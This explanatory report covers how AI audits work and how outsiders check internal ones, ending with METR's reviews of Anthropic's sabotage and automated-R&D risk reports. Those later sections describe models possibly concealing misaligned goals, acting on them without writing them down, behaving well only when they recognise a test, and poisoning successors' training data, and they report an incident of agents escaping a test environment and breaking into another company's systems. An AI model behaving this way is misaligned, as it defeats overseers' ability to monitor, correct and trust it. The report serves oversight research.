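# Who Checks AI Audits: Outside Review of Internal Audit Reports and What a Portable Report Should Contain

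## What is an AI audit, and who does which part of it?

An AI audit is a systematic check of an AI system, or of the organisation that builds or uses it, against stated criteria, ending in a reported conclusion. The organisation being audited is called the auditee. An audit can cover a single model, such as one that ranks job applicants, or a company's whole procedure for deciding which models are safe to release. The methods come from financial auditing, software engineering, social science and investigative journalism. The people who use them include company employees, consultants, reporters and civil servants.

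Companies do much of this checking themselves. An internal audit report is a written conclusion about a system's risks, or its compliance with rules, by the organisation that builds or uses it. Other people, such as a hospital thinking of buying the system or a regulator that suspects it breaks the law, then have to decide how far to believe the report, and they know much less about the system than its makers do. In *Auditing algorithms* (2022), the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), a group of four British regulators, describes audit as one remedy for this imbalance, because somebody with the right specialist knowledge examines the system and tells the others what it does.

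### Audits, evaluations and certificates

An evaluation measures something about a system. For example, an engineer might run a face-recognition model on ten thousand photographs and record its error rate for each age group. The evaluation becomes an audit when someone compares those error rates with a criterion, such as a company rule that no two groups' rates may differ by more than two percentage points, and reports whether the model meets it. The IEEE, an engineers' association that writes technical standards, defines a software audit as "an independent evaluation of conformance" to such things as regulations, plans and procedures. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart et al., 2020) starts from that definition.

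Everyday usage is looser. The DRCF itself uses "audit" for any assessment of an algorithmic system, from reading a company's policies to inspecting its data and models. However, it warns that where no commonly agreed standard exists, an auditor can offer advice but not assurance, which is a stated degree of confidence in the conclusion.

What the criteria cover also matters. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) separates audits of procedure (whether the company followed its own rules), controls (whether the safeguards work) and risk assessment (whether the company found the right dangers and estimated their size correctly). A developer that promised to attack its own safeguards every three months, and did so, has complied with its procedure even if every attack succeeded.

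Certification is a third party's formal statement that a product, process or management system meets a named standard. For example, a certifier might examine a medical-software firm and formally confirm that its procedures for managing AI risk meet an international standard. Accreditation is a higher body's formal recognition that the certifier is competent and impartial. In this example, a national accreditation body would check whether the certifier's staff know enough about machine learning to judge the firm.

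Auditors also sort audits by who carries them out:

- A first-party audit is the organisation's own. In 2018 Amazon abandoned a hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women.
- A second-party audit is the work of someone with an interest in the auditee, usually a customer. A bank that tests a supplier's credit-scoring model before buying it is doing one.
- A third-party audit is the work of an independent outsider. The news organisation ProPublica analysed a commercial score for predicting reoffending, and found that it wrongly flagged Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than white ones.

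Definitions of these labels vary. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock et al., 2022) counts hired contractors as second parties and reserves "third party" for people with no contract with the auditee. By that definition, a certifier paid by the auditee is a second party, though certifiers would normally call themselves third parties. In one case, academic contractors examined the code of pymetrics, a company that screens job candidates, and published the study with several pymetrics employees as co-authors. When the company marketed the result as a third-party audit, many researchers in the field objected in an open letter. Readers therefore learn little from the phrase "third-party audit" in an announcement unless the company also says who paid for the audit and on what terms.

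### Inside an internal audit

Raji and colleagues, most of them then at Google, designed an internal audit with five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. To illustrate the stages, they invented a consultancy, Company X, with declared AI principles and two clients. One client wants a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles, and the other wants a tool that screens for child abuse.

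During scoping, the auditors mostly read and hardly touch the system. They review the product team's requirements document, confirm which of the company's principles apply and look at similar products elsewhere. This stage produces an ethical review of the intended use and a social impact assessment, which sets out the harms the system could cause and how severe they would be. The worst outcome for the photo booth seems to be an annoyed customer, while a bad screening model could contribute to a child's death or to the needless separation of a family.

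In the mapping stage, the auditors find out who built what. They interview engineers and managers, draw a map of the system and its development, and review the records of earlier versions. They also begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a safety-engineering method for listing the foreseeable ways a design could fail and the consequences of each. The photo booth looks less trivial at this stage, because its camera may ignore people with autism or people whose culture has different norms about smiling. This stage produces a stakeholder map (everyone involved and their part in the work), the system map, a report on the interviews and the first version of the failure analysis.

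In the third stage, an artifact is any document that the development work should have produced. The two most important are model cards and datasheets. A model card describes how developers built a model, what they intend it for, and how it performs for different groups of people. A datasheet describes where a dataset came from and what it contains. According to the datasheet for the smile detector, about 78% of the faces in its training data belong to people aged 45 or under. The auditors produce a checklist of which documents exist and which are missing. They may order the product team to write the missing documents after the fact, or write them themselves. Writing the documents themselves is awkward because the auditors then rely on evidence they created.

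During testing, the auditors try to make the system fail, using the failure analysis to decide what to test. They might show the smile detector images chosen to confuse it. They might give the screening tool a range of profiles, varying details that correlate with race or income, to learn whether the model has picked up biased associations. They then produce the test results and a risk chart, which rates each risk as high, medium or low based on how often the failure occurred in the tests and how severe the earlier stages showed it to be. In the worked example, the smile detector performs worse for under-represented groups, which puts the company's fairness principle at risk.

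In the reflection stage, the auditors compare the results with the principles from the first stage. They finalise the risk analysis and write a mitigation plan with the engineers. All the paperwork goes into a design history file, an idea from the medical-device industry, which the auditors summarise in a report. Company X could retrain the smile detector on more varied faces, leave the automatic trigger off unless the customer opts in, and go ahead with it. The company might well delay or cancel the screening tool.

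The company and its clients are invented, so the example shows how the stages fit together but gives no evidence that they catch problems in a real firm. Raji and colleagues also leave two large decisions to the company: which systems to audit, and how close to equal a model's performance across groups must be, for which they have no general answer. A summary report need not disclose how the company made either decision.

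### Who does what

The work calls for several kinds of people, and none of them can answer the whole question.

| Who | What they contribute | What they cannot settle alone |
|---|---|---|
| Data scientists and engineers | Tests, data, code and technical documents | Whether a measured flaw is acceptable, or whether they ran the right tests |
| Governance and legal staff | Criteria, assignment of duties, sign-off | Whether the system meets the criteria in fact, or whether a regulator would read the law the same way |
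| Internal auditors | A check on both groups, independent of management but inside the firm | Whether outsiders should believe the result, since the auditee employs them |
| Outside certifiers | A finding that the auditee conforms to a named standard | Whether the standard covers the risks that matter, or whether the system is lawful |
| Regulators | Legal judgment and sanctions | The technical facts, which they need evidence to establish, and the state of the many systems they never examine |

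The first two rows depend on each other most closely. Statisticians have many definitions of fairness, and a model cannot satisfy all of them at once. Reid Blackman, head of the ethics consultancy Virtue, told Costanza-Chock and colleagues that choosing among them for a given use is a "substantive ethical qualitative decision". Testing cannot settle that choice. But a lawyer who has written a good criterion still needs someone to find out whether the model meets it. One study reviewed in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) is an audit of AI for reading X-rays and scans, in which a radiologist and a data scientist sit together for hours and go through every case the AI got wrong.

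On the last two rows, the DRCF regulators say that a certificate can give a regulator some confidence that a company is following its standards, but it does not guarantee compliance unless the regulator has agreed to trust the certifier's verdict. A regulator that does agree loses some control, but outside auditors can cover more systems than the regulator's own staff could. Direct inspection is slower but can go deeper. When Australia's competition authority inspected the algorithms of the hotel site Trivago, it found that the rankings favoured hotels that paid Trivago higher commissions over those with the cheapest rooms.

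### The three lines model

Large companies were dividing such duties long before they used AI. In the Institute of Internal Auditors' (IIA) 2020 version of the three lines model, first-line staff make and deliver the product and manage the risks that come with it. Second-line staff monitor and challenge the first line, and bring expertise in matters such as compliance, security or quality. The third line is internal audit, which examines how well the company governs itself and manages risk, and answers to the board. The IIA holds that second-line staff are "never fully independent from management", whatever their reporting lines, because they take part in management's decisions. Internal auditors protect their independence by staying out of those decisions and declining to give assurance on anything they run or have recently run. If the board wants assurance on such an activity, it must use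 a qualified outsider.

By that test, some of what AI companies have called auditing belongs in the second line. Costanza-Chock and colleagues observe that many large technology companies set up their audit teams inside engineering departments. Even in the five-stage procedure, the auditors help draft the mitigation plan, so a strict internal auditor would want somebody else to check whether it worked. The IIA reissued the model on 8 July 2026, according to its *Statements of Position*, and Mims (2026), in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, reports that the core structure is unchanged. IIA Belgium's *Statement of Position* summary adds that a head of internal audit who takes on second-line duties needs safeguards for the audit function's independence.

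In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) argues that companies building the most capable models need a true third line because dangerous abilities can appear unpredictably and go unnoticed. He also acknowledges that internal audit adds friction, that senior managers can capture it, and that its value depends on whether the people involved can recognise a bad practice.

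### How often anyone fills these roles

The field scan by Costanza-Chock and colleagues is the broadest attempt to find the people who audit AI. They catalogued 438 individuals and 189 organisations that audit AI or do closely related work, interviewed ten leading practitioners and received 152 survey replies. Only 56 respondents had ever taken part in an audit. Twelve identified themselves as first-party auditors, 16 as second-party (contractors, in the scan's usage) and 11 as third-party. An internal audit lead at a social media company told the interviewers that "there are literally no standards". Just 7% of auditors worked with a standardised framework and set of tools.

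The survey also covered what happens after an audit. Of 43 auditors, 65% lacked a commitment from the auditee to fix problems within a set time, and 80% of auditors had recommended changes that the auditee never made. The 2022 sample was small, self-selected and mainly from the United States, so it is better evidence of the obstacles auditors faced than of how common each kind of audit is.

More recently, Stelling and colleagues scored the published safety frameworks of twelve frontier AI developers against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They found internal audit "almost entirely absent". Seven of the twelve scored 0% on it: OpenAI, Meta, Amazon, NVIDIA, Magic, Naver and Cohere. Microsoft scored highest, at 50%, for placing its framework under the company's independent internal audit, though it did not make clear whether those auditors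 would examine AI risks or only paperwork. Commitments to outside review were more common. G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, scored 90% for promising annual external audits, and Anthropic scored 75% for roughly annual third-party reviews, which it limited to procedure.

The scores rate written promises, so a company that scored zero may have internal auditors who review its AI work every week, and a company with a high score may not do what it promised. Still, banks and airlines have had internal audit for decades, so a developer that wanted to commit to it would not have to invent it. Stelling and colleagues suggest that developers may score poorly on governance because they have not adopted mature practices, whereas in risk analysis such practices may not exist yet.

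The research literature is just as vague about who does the auditing. Davis and colleagues screened 4,259 documents and kept the 58 that dealt with audits of how an AI system's parts interact with each other and with their surroundings. Over half named no explicit auditor role. Fewer than 5% referred to an established standard or certification, and nearly 75% took an internal approach. The 58 documents contained more than 28 different ways of auditing, aimed at 33 different qualities. Davis and colleagues conclude that most of this work resembles evaluation more than audit, and say the two are not equivalent. Their review covers only part of the field, based on searches run in November 2024. About two thirds of the documents propose an audit method without applying an existing one, so the percentages reflect what researchers propose more than what companies do.

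None of these studies counts the audits that took place. They all report that the roles are often vague or unfilled, and that the people who do fill them are frequently insiders.

Insiders have better access to what they audit. In the field scan, no first-party auditor reported lacking the data or technical access the job required, while 58% of the contractors and half of the third-party auditors did. But insiders are less free to publish. About 30% of first- and second-party auditors could disclose their results half the time at most, while half of the third-party auditors could always disclose theirs. The groups are tiny, but the pattern is unsurprising, since companies require confidentiality from the people they let in.

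Suppose a company's auditors find the weakness in the smile detector, its engineers repair it, and the summary report correctly records an acceptable result. The photo-booth client still cannot tell this report from one by a careless team, or by a team whose manager removed the bad results, because all three could contain the same sentences. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that internal auditors share an interest with the people they audit, and they warn that audits can turn into "acts of reputation management". Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) write in *Can AI be Auditable?* that outsiders do not regard internal audits as credible or independent, partly because organisations conduct them in different ways and rarely share what they find.

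## How does an outsider test an internal audit report?

The photo-booth client has a report stating that the smile detector works acceptably for every age group. That statement could be wrong because of an honest mistake, selective results or faked evidence, and a check that catches one of these can easily miss another.

Independent validation means someone outside the auditee tests an internal conclusion using evidence the auditee did not select. Much outside checking falls short of this because the outsider sees only what the auditee provides.

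### Five ways to check a report

The client's options, from weakest to strongest, are:

| Method | Errors it can catch | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Read the report | Mistakes visible on the page, such as a conclusion about all ages drawn from tests on young adults | Any false or incomplete statement that fits the rest of the text |
| Ask for the evidence behind each claim | Claims with nothing behind them, and figures that somebody copied wrongly | Results the auditee leaves out, and convincing forgeries |
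| Trace selected claims to the original records | Documents written after the fact, and test runs missing from the report | Runs that nobody logged, altered logs, and badly designed tests |
| Reperform the auditee's tests | Slips in running or calculating a test, invented results, and one lucky run picked from many | Flaws in the test's design, and a model that the company prepared specially for the check |
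| Run new tests the auditee did not choose | Convenient test design, and a model tuned to pass the known tests | Systems the auditee never disclosed, very rare failures, and faked answers |

Tracing works best in both directions, because selective evidence usually consists of true statements and checking each one will not expose the selection. Suppose the engineers ran their age test nine times and the report gives only the best result. A client who traces that result back to its record will find that the numbers agree. The client would find the eight missing runs by starting from the log of all test runs and looking for each one in the report.

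Reperformance means repeating an internal test, on the same or new data, to see whether the result holds. If the client reruns the age test on the same photographs the auditors used and gets a very different answer, somebody made an error or invented the result. Using new photographs also shows whether the result holds for other faces, although a small difference may be due to chance. If the original test never included people in dim light, neither kind of rerun will reveal a problem with dim light, and finding it would take a new test.

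### What financial auditors do first

Accountants have long had rules for relying on somebody else's internal checks. Under the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's *ISA 610 (Revised 2013), Using the Work of Internal Auditors* (2013), an external auditor of a company's accounts must first judge whether the internal auditors' position protects their objectivity, whether they are competent, and whether they work systematically, with documented procedures and quality control. If they fail on any of these, the external auditor may not use any of their work, so even highly skilled internal auditors are ruled out if they lack objectivity.

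If the internal auditors pass, the external auditor decides how much of their work to use. The more judgment a task involves, and the higher the risk of a serious misstatement, the more the external auditor must do directly. For example, the external auditor can leave internal auditors to watch a stock count, but not to judge whether the company can stay in business.

The external auditor then reads the internal reports, checks that the conclusions follow from the work, and reperforms some of that work. The standard allows reperformance on similar items if the original ones are unavailable. Reperformance need not cover every area, but it should concentrate on those with the most judgment and the highest risk. The IAASB considers it more persuasive than interviewing the internal auditors, watching them or reading their files. The external auditor alone remains responsible for the final opinion.

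Much internal AI auditing would fail the entry conditions because audit teams are often part of engineering departments, as Costanza-Chock and colleagues observed. Under ISA 610, tests by people with operational duties count as part of the company's controls, so the external auditor has to examine them like any other control. Competence is also harder to establish. An accountant can check internal auditors' professional qualifications and membership of professional bodies, but an outsider has to judge AI auditors mainly by their working papers. A complete file of those papers, like the design history file that Raji and colleagues proposed, is therefore more important than it would be in accounting.

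ISA 610's rule about judgment transfers well to AI audits, but it leaves outsiders less internal work to rely on. Somebody has to choose the test, the groups to compare and the acceptable gap between them. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues note in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that the most capable systems have no universally accepted audit criteria detailed enough to settle such choices. An outsider who followed ISA 610 on a question like whether a model can help make a biological weapon would have to redo most of the work, and would use the internal report mainly to decide where to look.

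Reperformance is harder with AI. Last year's invoices stay the same, but a developer may have replaced the model before the outsider arrives. The outsider may also need the company's engineers to run the test, because the company won't let the model leave its servers. ISA 610 covers a similar arrangement called direct assistance. Internal auditors may carry out procedures under the external auditor's direction if the company agrees in writing not to interfere, and the external auditor must check some of the underlying evidence. Internal auditors may not assist with work they have reported on themselves. AI reviewers could adopt that rule unchanged, so that the engineers who ran the original test would not repeat it.

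### How many cases are enough?

Suppose the smile detector fails for a share p of customers. One randomly chosen customer gets a working photo booth with probability 1 − p, and n of them all do with probability (1 − p)^n. A random sample of n customers therefore finds at least one failure with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n

If the detector fails for 5% of customers, a sample of 20 has only a 64% chance of including a failure. To raise this to 95%, the client needs a sample of 59, the smallest n for which 0.95^n is at most 0.05. Rarer failures need much larger samples: 299 cases for a failure rate of 1%, and 2,995 for a rate of 0.1%.

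The same arithmetic limits what a test with no failures can prove. Suppose the client tests the detector on 60 random customers and it works for all of them. A detector with a true failure rate of 4.9% would pass that test about one time in 20, so at the usual 95% confidence the client can rule out only failure rates above roughly 5%. That may be good enough for a photo booth, but the tool that screens for child abuse could pass the same test and still be wrong about nearly one family in 20.

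A claim about a particular group needs a large enough sample from that group. A sample of 59 with the same age mix as the smile detector's training data would contain about 13 people over 45, which gives only a 49% chance of revealing a 5% failure rate in that age group.

None of these figures holds if the auditee picks the cases. Suppose the company has logged 20,000 uses of the booth, including 1,000 failures, and its staff choose 60 for the client to check. If they choose only successes, the client has no chance of finding a failure, even if it checks 6,000 cases.

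The choice of cases can also mislead without anyone being dishonest. The engineers might export 10,000 cases from well-lit booths because those are the easiest to get, and only 50 of these might be failures. If the client draws 59 of them at random, the chance of finding a failure is about 26% instead of 95%, because the failure rate in this set is only 0.5%. The formula describes the set the client draws from, which the company chose. A careful client would first ask for the whole log, compare its length with an independent count such as the number of payments, and then draw the cases without the company's help.

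### What the outsider can reach

Testing outputs in this way requires only black-box access, which lets the outsider give the system inputs and see its outputs. White-box access lets the outsider inspect the model's internals, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and activations (the values it computes while handling an input), and train it further. Organisational access covers people and records, such as engineers, meetings, incident files and the minutes of release decisions.

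*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argued that querying a model is not enough to audit it rigorously. A language model accepts far more inputs than anyone can try, so testers have to guess which ones matter, and some failures appear only with inputs that nobody would guess. Queries can therefore reveal failures but cannot prove that there are none. A developer that knows the test questions can also change the model's answers to them without fixing the flaw.

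With white-box access, an auditor can calculate which small changes to an input would make the model more likely to fail. The auditor can also train the model on a few harmful examples to see whether a dangerous ability has been removed or only suppressed. Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, the tendency to pander to users' views. An auditor who can only query the model can look for pandering in conversations with conservatives and liberals, while one who can also read its activations can test whether they contain any trace of the user's politics. Finding no trace is stronger evidence that the model doesn't adapt its answers to the user's politics than finding no pandering in the conversations, although methods for reading activations are still imperfect.

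*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the necessary minimum because it provides concrete evidence about the particular system under audit. The two positions are compatible. Auditors need to see what the finished system does, even if they have read every design document, and they may also need more than its outputs to understand why it behaves that way.

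More recent experiments show that the value of deeper access depends on the question. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied their size, what they could access and how many queries they could make. When the task was to estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups, more queries and a larger auditing network generally helped more than access to the model's internals. This makes sense because the auditor can estimate that gap from the model's outputs alone.

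The second task was to detect a developer that secretly returned the model's answer to a different input. Auditors who saw only the model's final answers did no better than chance, however many queries they made. Access to the model's internals improved detection, but it stayed far from perfect. The models in both tasks were tiny and used artificial data, so the exact figures will not carry over to a commercial system. But the result shows that the sampling arithmetic also assumes the answers are genuine, since 59 randomly chosen cases prove nothing if the company fakes them.

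Access to a model's internals also has limits. In a third task, auditors with full access learned to spot one kind of lie by large language models, scoring 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On kinds of lie they had not trained on, they averaged 0.67, and for some kinds more access made them worse. Goyal and colleagues also cite an auditing game in which a team with a model's weights and training data uncovered the model's hidden objective, while a team that could only query the model did not.

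Outside evaluators also need enough time with the model. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish access to the model, information about it and time. They note that two outside evaluators, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper also recommends lasting access to the same version of a model, so that others can repeat a test and developers find it harder to show only their best runs.

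The usual labels for levels of access can confuse readers. Charnock and colleagues use "grey-box" for a limited view of a model's internals, while *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses it for access to logs, prompts and other records of a system in use, but not to any internals. An outsider's report should therefore list what the outsider could access.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests shortly before release miss the risks of models a company already uses internally, and that many risks depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model. It cites an incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, the only outside investigation was by three researchers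 who spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They were limited to seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved.

In September 2026 the heads of several AI companies promised to give "embedded" evaluators the same kind of access as employees. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that such assessments run continuously, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that also reviews companies' risk reports, had begun to receive this access. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described its pilot as much more restrictive than the promised "employee level" access. The label "embedded" therefore doesn't guarantee that evaluators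 had such access. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks evaluators to disclose the access they had and the terms of their work.

### Checking a company against its own promises

An outsider with organisational access can check whether a company follows its safety framework, which is its published policy for managing severe risks. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this compliance review from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework and the way the company applies it are good enough to control the risks.

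Frameworks contain promises that almost any conduct would satisfy, such as to "solicit internal and external feedback". One solution is to turn each promise into an objective and then into controls, which are specific practices that a reviewer can mark as present or absent. For example, a company might promise to keep its safety case (the documented argument that a model is safe enough) accurate after release. The controls could include naming two staff members to monitor it, holding a meeting after each release and reviewing the main threats every quarter. The reviewer then tests a random sample of the controls for each objective.

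When an objective has only a few controls, a random sample can easily miss a broken one. If one of five controls is broken and the reviewer tests two at random, the chance of testing the broken one is 40%. For a serious risk, it would be safer to test all five and to look for the record of every quarterly review instead of one.

Homewood and colleagues sort the evidence into four tiers. Structural sources, such as organisation charts and board minutes, show how the company intends to govern itself. Procedural sources, such as internal reports and approval emails, show whether it has put its policies into practice. Operational sources, such as staff interviews and observed meetings, show how people work from day to day. Technical sources include system logs and tests of the models. Their minimalist review uses only structural sources and grades the company's promises as written, and the public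 learns only that a review took place. The comprehensive version uses all four tiers and a full set of controls. A company could truthfully announce a "third-party review" after either, although the minimalist one is little more than a reading of the company's documents.

Interviews can reveal problems that were never written down, but staff may hold back. They may fear retaliation, lawsuits or breaching their confidentiality agreements, and some have a financial interest in the model's release. Homewood and colleagues suggest private interviews, anonymous surveys and protection for whistleblowers. These steps make it safer to speak openly but don't guarantee that staff will, so a reviewer should still compare what they say with the logs.

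### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable systems. A conclusion's level rises with the amount of access and checking behind it. The dates in the last column are estimates they made in January 2026.

| Level | Time | Scope and access | What the auditor takes on trust | Feasible when |
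|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | One system: queries to several versions, some internal documents, interviews with key staff | Most of what the company states | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | One or more systems and wider company practices: some model internals, samples of logs, incident records, interviews across departments | That the sampled areas are typical and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Early to mid-2026 |
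| AAL-3, high | Several years | The whole company: full access to all models, and authority to examine any system or decision | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Possibly early 2027, with major investment |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The whole company and its hardware: several independent teams, surprise inspections, logs that reveal tampering | That nobody has found a completely new way to evade the checks | Possibly late 2027, with major investment |

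An AAL-1 audit can find obvious faults, such as a dangerous ability that shows up in standard tests. At AAL-2, the auditors rerun a sample of the company's own evaluations, so they can also catch carelessness and cherry-picked results. They could still miss a secret training run or a sophisticated fraud. AAL-3 should expose most concealment. AAL-4 is meant to work even if the company cheats at every opportunity. It relies partly on cryptographic checks and might one day be used to verify agreements between states.

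Audits at higher levels also cover more of the company, which reduces what Brundage and colleagues call abstraction errors, where an auditor judges a part correctly but treats it as the whole. For example, a developer's public chatbot may be well protected while its staff use a more capable model with fewer safeguards. An AAL-1 audit of the chatbot could be accurate but leave out the internal model, which is the greater danger.

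Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI, which they define as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. The most advanced developers should, in their view, aim to reach AAL-2 soon. They estimate, very roughly, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, while the two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year. They do not settle which companies should eventually need AAL-3 or AAL-4.

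By the paper's timetable, AAL-2 should be possible now, and an embedded evaluator with real employee-like access would have much of what it requires. Several of the paper's authors work at likely candidates to do these audits, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they know the work well but also have an interest in it. The levels also rest on expert judgment about what each kind of audit should catch, not on measured detection rates. The auditing game with the hidden objective suggests a way to measure those rates. A company could plant known errors in its test records and count how many an AAL-2 team finds.

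## What have outside reviews of AI companies' own risk reports found?

A risk report is a developer's written argument that the dangers of its models are acceptably low, which makes it a kind of internal audit report. METR published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026, and its team began embedded work at the company in October 2026. Each time, METR agreed that the risk in question was low but found fault with part of Anthropic's argument.

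### October 2025: the pilot report and the grading method

Anthropic's pilot report assessed the risk of sabotage by two models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Sabotage here means that a misaligned model, one with aims its developers did not intend, acts on its own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic described nine ways this could happen, such as a model poisoning its successors' training data. It judged the overall risk very low but not negligible, mainly because Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning during them, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations. Anthropic published the report alongside an internal review by its Alignment Stress-Testing team.

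METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on the full report, a draft of the internal review, samples of test data and interviews with key employees. METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions its verdict would depend on and asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report.

METR then picked out the report's main claims and rated each one separately on three questions:

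- **Adequacy of information:** does the company explain its evidence clearly, or are there ambiguities it could easily remove by sharing more?
- **Analytical rigor:** does the reasoning support the claim, and does the stated confidence match the strength of the evidence?
- **Agreement:** does METR believe the claim, given the evidence in the report and from anywhere else?

METR also grades each problem it finds as minor, significant or critical. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the report's key conclusion. A significant issue creates real uncertainty about a claim but does not overturn the key conclusion, and a critical issue is likely to affect that conclusion. METR found no critical issues in its October, March or May reviews.

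In the pilot, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low. It mainly disagreed with Anthropic's argument that if Opus 4 had bad aims, it would reveal them in its chain of thought, the text a model writes while working through a problem. METR replied that a model might act on bad aims "instinctually", without writing them down, and that the evaluations in the report would not necessarily expose this. It considered this unlikely in Opus 4, so its confidence fell only slightly. Anthropic had also cited the ease of tricking Opus 4 into breaking its rules as evidence that it could not carry out complicated plans. METR had a smaller objection to this, which it considered barely evidence because a model that is easy to trick may still be capable.

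An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the final version lists 3 and 9. The number fell because Anthropic fixed many of the problems between drafts, although METR also added some new issues to the list. Much of the review's benefit therefore came before publication. METR acknowledged that it had to assume good faith behind many of Anthropic's answers, and that its process would not hold up against a developer trying to game it.

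### March 2026: Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's next sabotage report covered a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, METR (2026) reviewed the versions dated 11 February and 3 March because it expected Anthropic to revise the public text to resemble the later one. Anthropic gave METR the five passages missing from the public version, a draft internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions.

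METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. It disagreed with the report on two main points.

One of METR's concerns was that Anthropic's tests for misaligned goals relied on artificial scenarios. A model that recognises a test may behave well only because it is being watched, and Anthropic had not analysed in depth how much this affected the results. METR also knew of some low-severity misbehaviour that the tests had missed, so it thought there might be more. It marked itself "uncertain" about the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from such an assessment.

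The other concerned how much the model could do by itself. Anthropic's main evidence for an upper limit was a small survey of its employees, and METR did not think the survey would reliably catch a dangerous new ability.

Anthropic's private answers changed some of the grades. For example, Anthropic had used an automated scan to look for training tasks that might reward a model for seeking power. The scan had failed on 4% of the tasks, but Anthropic told METR that people had done a basic check of those, so METR downgraded the issue from significant to minor. Anthropic also disclosed flaws in a test of whether Opus 4.6 could complete a suspicious side task unnoticed, and said the model's true score was probably lower than the published one. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

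### May 2026: the survey of 16 staff

A staff survey was also the main support for a section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on automated research and development (R&D). The fear is that a model able to do researchers' work could speed up the development of AI, or of weapons, with catastrophic results. Anthropic concluded that this risk was very low for Opus 4.6 and any less capable Anthropic model. Its argument had four steps:

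1. Anthropic's staff do not think Opus 4.6 could soon replace an entry-level researcher at the company.
2. Opus 4.6 is therefore not close to fully automating AI research.
3. AI research gives early warning of automation in other fields, so Opus 4.6 is not close to automating those either.
4. The risk of a catastrophe from automated research is therefore very low.

Anthropic relied on opinion at step 1 because most of its tests of autonomous ability had saturated (models now scored too high to be told apart). According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the crucial survey question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and scaffolding (the software that lets a model act). The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

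Of the 16 employees, 11 chose that answer and 5 did not. Anthropic messaged the five directly and later wrote that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. But one of the five never gave a direct answer. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", and wrote in the report that "none of the participants" believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. METR proposed a more accurate summary: after follow-up, 15 participants put the chance below 50%, and one did not directly answer.

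The miscount was easy to correct, but the survey would have been weak even if all 16 answers had been clear. An employee who thought there was a 40% chance that Opus 4.6 could replace a junior colleague would have had to tick the same box as one who thought it was impossible. If all 16 had put the chance at 40%, Anthropic could have reported a unanimous result, even though a 40% chance is not very low. METR recommended adding an option such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)", or letting people write in any percentage.

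METR also had doubts about how Anthropic had asked the question and treated the answers:

- Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied higher risk. They might have felt more pressure to give a reassuring answer in conversation than on a form, and nobody asked the other eleven whether they wanted to revise theirs upwards. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, but it had only summaries of the conversations.
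- The survey's title and opening line told staff that the company would use it to decide whether Opus 4.6 had reached ASL-4, a higher level in Anthropic's safety policy. A label above the key question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months.
- People may be poor judges of the matter. METR had run randomised trials on whether AI makes software developers more productive, and this experience made it sceptical that people answer such surveys accurately, particularly about the limits of a model they have barely used.
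- Sixteen is a small number of people.

METR graded the wide answer box and the reliance on staff judgment as significant issues, and the follow-ups, the wording and the sample size as minor ones.

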